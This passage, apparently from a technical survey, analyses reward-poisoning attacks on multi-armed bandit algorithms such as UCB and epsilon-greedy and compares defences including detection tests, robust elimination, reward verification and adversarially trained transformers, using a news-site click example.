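The main guarantee does not apply to clicks. With three articles, a noise level of 1/2 and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is about 1.6, and no reward between 0 and 1 can exceed the target's mean by that much. If the attacker reports zeros for an article from the first time it is shown, the article's recorded average stays at zero.

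Even an attack that starts late can go unnoticed. Suppose article 1 has 30 clicks from 60 views when the attacker begins setting its rewards to zero. Its confidence intervals would separate only after about 650 total views, but in a run of a million rounds, UCB stops showing the article after about 530.

### Learners other than UCB and epsilon-greedy

If each arm's intervals share a point, those points could be the arms' true means, so an undetected record looks like an honest one. Theorem 3 uses this to extend the UCB result to any algorithm that is certain to have low regret whenever the recorded averages stay close to some fixed set of means. In this extension, the first reward has to exceed the target's mean by more than $2\beta(1)$ instead of $\beta(1)$.

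The result does not extend to every good learner. Wang and colleagues construct one that behaves almost exactly like UCB under genuine rewards and pulls each inferior arm only on the order of $\log T$ times in expectation, but also has random rules triggered by exact reward values. An attacker who knows these rules can control the learner almost always, at logarithmic attack cost and with little risk of an alarm, whatever the gap. Nobody would deploy such an algorithm, but it proves that low regret and the test are not enough by themselves to prevent an undetected attack. Neither result covers Thompson sampling, because its random draws put it outside Theorem 3 and the constructed learner is a different algorithm.

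### The simulations

Wang and colleagues ran Jun and colleagues' attacks against learners that used the test. They tried ten arms over 10,000 rounds and thirty arms over 20,000 rounds, with Gaussian rewards, a noise level of 0.1, $\delta=0.05$ and 20 repetitions. They drew the arms' means from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and varied the gap between arm 1 and the target from $\beta(1)/8$ to $64\beta(1)$.

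They plot the detection rates for each gap and describe them as high, with almost no difference between ten and thirty arms. Under UCB, most alarms came right after the learner had pulled every arm once, when the first large perturbations arrived. Under epsilon-greedy, the alarms were more spread out.

This design makes detection easy. The arms' mean rewards typically differ by ten times the noise level, so even when arm 1's mean is close to the target's, some other arm's mean is probably far above the target's, and the attacker has to alter that arm's rewards conspicuously.

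A second experiment counted target pulls under Jun and colleagues' attack and under the stealthy attack. The count stopped at the first alarm, so the comparison assumes that an alarm ends the attack. Jun and colleagues' attack achieved few target pulls, while the stealthy attack ran to the end of the experiment.

A third experiment gives the theory its clearest support. It fixed the first reward above the target's mean by either $0.8\beta(1)$ or $1.2\beta(1)$. The stealthy attack made target pulls grow linearly with the smaller gap but failed with the larger one.

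The epsilon-greedy runs are weaker evidence of how well an attack can control the learner. They used c = 500, so with ten arms the learner chose at random in all of the first 5,000 rounds and in about 85% of the 10,000 rounds overall. No attack could therefore have made it pull the target arm in nearly every round.

### What an alarm means

The limit on false alarms holds only if genuine rewards keep the same distribution. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) write in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that, in practice, when the intervals have no common point, the quantity being estimated has probably drifted. For example, if an aging news article's click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after 10,000 views, the test raises an alarm about 3,500 views later, even though nobody has tampered with the rewards.

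The delay is long because the old clicks dilute the new ones in the running average. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) start a new series of intervals at every observation, so some intervals use only recent data. They declare a change when the intervals of all the series no longer share a point. With this method, a few hundred views would be enough to detect the change in the ageing article, even at an error level of one in a million. Their basic guarantee limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the probability of ever having one. Detecting the change faster does not show whether an attacker or the readers caused it.

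Wang and colleagues mention that the learner could restart its estimates after an alarm, but they don't study its response further. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) analyses restarts when rewards change without tampering, where discarding old data makes sense. Under an attack, a restart discards the early genuine rewards that exposed the tampering, and the rewards collected afterwards may be altered from the start.

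Two earlier algorithms, from *The best of both worlds* (2012) and *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), test whether rewards look random and switch to Exp3.P, a variant of EXP3, if they do not. A strong attacker who keeps altering rewards after the switch can still mislead the learner unless the learner can verify some of the rewards.

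## Can a learner be built to withstand the attack?

A learner that does well on genuine rewards cannot also withstand every strong attacker. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learner's regret without an attack is at most R, a strong attacker can force regret proportional to T with a budget (an upper limit on the attack cost) of order R. A defence can still raise the attack cost, but the learner then either has more regret on clean data or needs access to some rewards that the attacker cannot touch.

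### Two problems that look the same

The proof uses two bandit problems without noise, described here for two arms. In the first problem, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/4, arm 2 always gives 1/8, and there is no attack. Each pull of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the regret, so a learner with expected regret of at most R pulls arm 2 at most 8R times on average. By Markov's inequality, it pulls arm 2 fewer than 16R times with probability at least 1/2.

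In the second problem, arm 2 pays 3/8 and is the better arm. Whenever the learner pulls it, the attacker subtracts 1/4, and the learner records 1/8. The learner's records look exactly as they would in the first problem, so it behaves in the same way. With probability at least 1/2, it pulls arm 2 fewer than 16R times, the attacker spends less than 4R, and the learner loses 1/8 in every other round. Its regret is then at least

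$$\frac{T-16R}{8}.$$

For example, if a learner's regret over a million clean rounds is at most 1,000, an attacker with a budget of 4,000 can make it lose more than 120,000 with probability at least 1/2. With K arms, the attacker can make the best arm the one the learner pulls least, so a budget of $4R/(K-1)$ is enough.

A learner that withstands every attack with budget C must have regret of at least about $(K-1)C/4$ on the first problem, where nobody attacks it. A learner with logarithmic regret can therefore withstand every attack only if the budget is at most of order log T.

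### Weak attackers are much easier to resist

To hide arm 2 from an unpredictable learner, a weak attacker would have to lower its reward in every round. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures a weak attack by adding up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. By this measure, hiding arm 2 takes a total change of T/4.

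This defense works only if the learner is unpredictable. UCB makes no random choices, so a weak attacker who knows the algorithm and its records can calculate which arm it will pull next and alter only that arm's reward.

Lykouris and colleagues built a learner that runs several copies of an elimination algorithm side by side. Each copy tries the arms in turn and drops those that look clearly worse. In every round, the learner picks one copy at random, with slower copies picked less often. A copy used in one round out of a thousand receives about a thousandth of the corruption on average, so it behaves almost as if the data were clean. When a slow copy drops an arm, the faster copies have to drop it too.

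Write $s_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ for the amount by which arm i falls short of the best arm. The expected regret of this learner is at most of order

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i>0}\frac{KC+\log T}{s_i}\,\log(KT),$$

and the learner does not need to know C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved on this in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019). Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm for good. It works in epochs and pulls each arm at random, less often the worse the arm looked in the previous epoch. The corruption then adds only about KC to a regret of order $(\log T)^2$. For a fixed number of arms, a weak attacker therefore needs a budget proportional to T to defeat BARBAR.

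As with EXP3, these guarantees do not cover a strong attacker, who pays only for rewards that the learner records.

### When the learner knows the attacker's budget

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, protect the learner by adding C/N, the most that a budget of C can move an average of N rewards, to its confidence radius. The learner pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average is below the highest one by more than

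$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N}}+\frac CN\right),$$

where N is the number of pulls each remaining arm has had. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never drops the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues had used the same rule against weak attackers who have a known budget. It also works against strong attackers because it does not depend on randomness.

An inferior arm stays in the rotation for at most

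$$\frac{64\log(2KT/\delta)}{s_i^2}+\frac{8C}{s_i}$$

pulls. Each pull costs $s_i$, so the attack adds at most 8C to the regret for each inferior arm. With $\delta=K/T$, the total regret is of order

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i>0}\frac{\log T}{s_i}+KC.$$

The KC term is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows C. Suppose one of K arms gives a small reward $\eta$ and the others give nothing. The attacker can hide the good arm by reporting zero for its first $C/\eta$ pulls. A learner that searches for it needs on the order of $KC/\eta$ rounds to try every arm often enough, and it loses $\eta$ in nearly all of them, for a total loss on the order of KC. A weak attacker, which can't see the learner's choice, has to use $\eta$ of its budget in every round. It can therefore hide the arm for only $C/\eta$ rounds and cause a loss of about C, which is smaller by a factor of about K.

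The wider radius also reduces reward when nobody attacks, because the learner cannot detect that the budget is unused. Even with perfectly accurate averages, the learner must pull an inferior arm at least $2C/s_i$ times before dropping it. The table shows the effect on the news site over a million rounds, with $\delta=K/T$ and averages equal to the true click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Assumed budget | Pulls of article 2 before the learner drops it | Clicks lost without an attack |
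|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,300 | 1,700 |
| 300 | 21,700 | 3,700 |
| 3,000 | 92,300 | 17,400 |
| 30,000 | never dropped | about 100,000 |

The learner in the last row is so cautious that it loses as many clicks as a site that picks articles at random. Adding C/N to UCB's bonus would have a similar effect, because an inferior arm would then need at least about $C/s_i$ pulls before its bonus fell below its shortfall.

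Assuming a modest attack budget can greatly reduce the loss, however. On this site, an attacker who erases about 300 clicks can take over UCB and make it lose nearly 200,000. If the learner assumes a budget of 300 and the attacker uses all of it, the loss is at most about 4,600 clicks, ignoring noise.

The protection can fail if the attacker's budget is larger than the learner assumed. If the learner assumes a budget of 300, an attacker who erases about 3,900 clicks makes it drop articles 1 and 2. The learner never tries them again, so the attacker can then stop.

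### When the budget is unknown

A learner that does not know the attacker's budget can assume $C=\sqrt{T/K}$. If the real budget is no larger, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors; otherwise, it may be linear. No learner can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem, because some arms are too close together to distinguish quickly, so this protection raises worst-case regret by at most logarithmic factors. The increase is more noticeable on an easier problem. Without an attack, the news site would lose about 5,300 clicks by assuming a budget of about 577, compared with 1,700 by assuming a budget of zero.

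Wang, Liu and colleagues propose two ways to make the transition less abrupt. One divides the run into phases, doubling the length of each phase and halving the assumed budget. Early on, when each average contains few rewards, the learner is cautious. A late phase may assume too small a budget and drop the best arm, but by then the averages contain so many rewards that a surviving arm must be nearly as good. The regret is at most of order

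$$\sqrt{KT}+KC^2,$$

again up to logarithmic factors. The square is necessary. By the argument with the two look-alike problems, a budget of order $\sqrt T$ can force linear regret on a learner whose clean regret is of order $\sqrt T$, so the term that contains C has to reach T when C reaches $\sqrt T$.

The other method runs about $\log_2T$ copies of the elimination algorithm with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, while a second algorithm learns which copy to use. Depending on the choice of second algorithm, the regret bound is of order $KC\sqrt T$ or $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$. The $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ bound stays sublinear for budgets up to nearly $T^{2/3}$, but it is still of order $T^{2/3}$ when the budget is tiny.

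The experiments used ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, and each run lasted 200,000 rounds. Every learner faced the attack that Jun and colleagues designed for UCB, with a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000, and the attack stopped when the budget ran out. The learners that were given the budget kept their regret sublinear, except the one designed for weak attackers, which did badly, as did UCB. Among the learners that were not given the budget, only those that choose between copies still had sublinear regret at a budget of 9,000.

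These results are better than the theory for unknown budgets guarantees. With ten arms and a budget of 3,000, $KC^2$ is 90 million and $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ is about 590,000, so both bounds exceed the number of rounds. The learners probably did well because the attack was designed for UCB. An attacker who exploited the learners' elimination rules could do more damage with the same budget.

### Checking some of the rewards

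A learner facing an attacker with an unlimited budget needs information that the attacker cannot alter. Rangi and colleagues let the learner verify a reward's true value, for example through an audit or a secure channel. Verification takes substantial resources, so the learner should use it sparingly.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward during an initial exploration phase. When the learner has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T, it commits to that arm and ignores all later rewards. The attacker then has nothing to attack, because the learner never uses an unverified reward. The expected regret is of order $\sum\log T/s_i$, as for UCB without an attack, and the expected number of verifications is of order

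$$\sum_{i:\,s_i>0}\frac{\log T}{s_i^2}.$$

The news site could use the elimination rule, with an assumed budget of 0, as its exploration phase. It would verify about 25,500 of the million page views (2.5%) and then show article 1 for the rest of the run.

With a small probability, Secure-ETC keeps exploring until the horizon. Secure-UCB builds verification into UCB, so it mixes exploration and exploitation throughout instead of exploring in a separate phase. Rangi and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker does, its expected regret and number of verifications have the same orders as Secure-ETC's. They also show that any consistent learner needs at least order log T verifications. If the attacker reports zero reward in every unverified round, the learner can learn only from the verified ones.

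Another of their theorems seems to contradict this. If the learner may verify at most B rewards and the attacker has no limit, there is always a problem on which the expected regret is at least

$$cT\sqrt{K/B}$$

for some constant c. To bring this down to $\sqrt{KT}$, the best possible worst-case regret without an attack, B would have to be proportional to T.

The two results are consistent because the number of verifications needed depends on how close the arms are. Secure-UCB uses about $\log T$ verifications for fixed means, but the factor $1/s_i^2$ can be huge, and the learner does not know it in advance. For any fixed limit B, some problems need more than B verifications. In the proof, all arms have mean 1/2 except one, which is better by about $\sqrt{K/B}$. The attacker replaces every unverified reward with a fair coin flip, and B verified rewards are too few to find the better arm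 reliably.

Suppose a site can verify at most 10,000 page views of two articles with click rates of 0.50 and 0.51. After 5,000 verified views of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same size as the true difference, so the worse article comes out ahead about 16% of the time. In those cases, a site with no other information shows the worse article for the rest of the run, so its expected loss grows in proportion to T. With Secure-UCB, the site would keep verifying until it could tell the articles apart.

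Limited verification is more useful when the attacker's budget is also limited. Rangi and colleagues combine it with BARBAR to defend against weak attackers. The learner verifies the first $B/K$ pulls of each arm and later keeps the arm's estimate within a band around the verified average. For a fixed number of arms, the attack then adds at most about $\min(C, T/\sqrt B)$ to the regret, up to logarithmic factors. They leave open how to use limited verification efficiently against a strong attacker with an unknown budget.

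### Exploring forever

A learner without verified rewards can still recover from any attack whose budget is a vanishing fraction of T, if it incurs a constant loss per round. One such method, which Zuo calls the smoothed myopic response, is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration probability $\epsilon$, so the learner pulls each arm other than the current leader with probability $\rho=\epsilon/K$.

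After t rounds, every arm has at least about $\rho t$ pulls, so an attacker with budget C can have shifted each average by at most about $C/(\rho t)$. UCB's guaranteed minimum grows only with log T, but here the number of pulls grows in proportion to t and eventually dilutes any sublinear budget. Once the shift is small compared with the differences between the arms, the best arm takes the lead again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and T is large enough, then with probability at least $1-1/T$ the learner's total reward, measured in true means, is at least

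$$(1-\epsilon)\,T\mu^*-o(T).$$

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the learner's regret is already linear without an attack. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the news site would show each of articles 2 and 3 in one round out of thirty and lose about 10,000 clicks in a million rounds, or 2% of the maximum. An attacker with a budget of 300 could keep article 3 in the lead for about 30,000 rounds. To keep it there for the whole million, the attacker would have to erase about 10,000 clicks, more than thirty times as many as against UCB.

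Zuo also analyses a variant called the quantal response, in which an arm's probability of being chosen rises exponentially with the ratio of its average reward to the highest average. This variant explores promising arms more often than poor ones and has the same guarantee.

Zuo tested both methods over 100,000 rounds on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and turned every reward of 1 from the better arm into 0 until the budget ran out. With more exploration, the learner found the better arm sooner but collected less reward afterwards. For the smoothed myopic response, a simple calculation suggests that the attacker can keep the better arm looking worse for $1{,}000/0.3\approx3{,}300$ pulls, which takes about $3{,}300/\rho$ rounds.

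| $\rho$ | Round in which the better arm takes the lead | Share of best possible reward, attacked | Share without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | not within 100,000 | 41% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 67,000 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 82% | 88% |

With $\rho=0.02$, $\epsilon$ is 0.04, so the learner is guaranteed 96% of the best possible reward in the long run. In this test it would get 41%, because 100,000 rounds are too few for the $o(T)$ term to become small.

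### Training a learner against attackers

All these defences follow hand-designed rules. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) instead trains a neural network to resist attacks. It starts with a transformer that has learned from many bandit problems to predict the best arm from past pulls and rewards. It then trains the transformer further while attackers learn to reduce the transformer's true reward. On a new bandit, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through the growing record of pulls and rewards.

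Each test bandit had five arms, with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a noise level of 0.3, and ran for 500 rounds. The attacker could alter each reward with probability 0.4. The basic attacker learned one fixed amount per arm to add to the reward. The table gives the average regret. In the third column, each learner faces attackers trained specifically against it. In the last column, the attacker picks its fixed amounts at random.

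| Learner | No attack | Attack trained against it | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Same network without that training | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |

Corruption-robust UCB discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before averaging. Against trained attackers, this helped only slightly, while the network's regret was less than a third of any hand-designed learner's. But under random attacks, the network did no better than ordinary UCB and worse than the robust version.

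An attacker that could react to the learner's past pulls raised the network's regret to about 88. Training against such adaptive attackers lowered that regret to 37, but regret without an attack rose from about 14 to 21.

Unlike the attackers that control UCB and epsilon-greedy, these attackers try to reduce reward without promoting a particular arm, and they leave about 60% of the rewards genuine. The network also benefits from being tested on the same distribution of bandits it was trained on. Sasnauskas and colleagues prove no regret bound for it and did not test it against an attacker who can alter every reward from the non-target arms.
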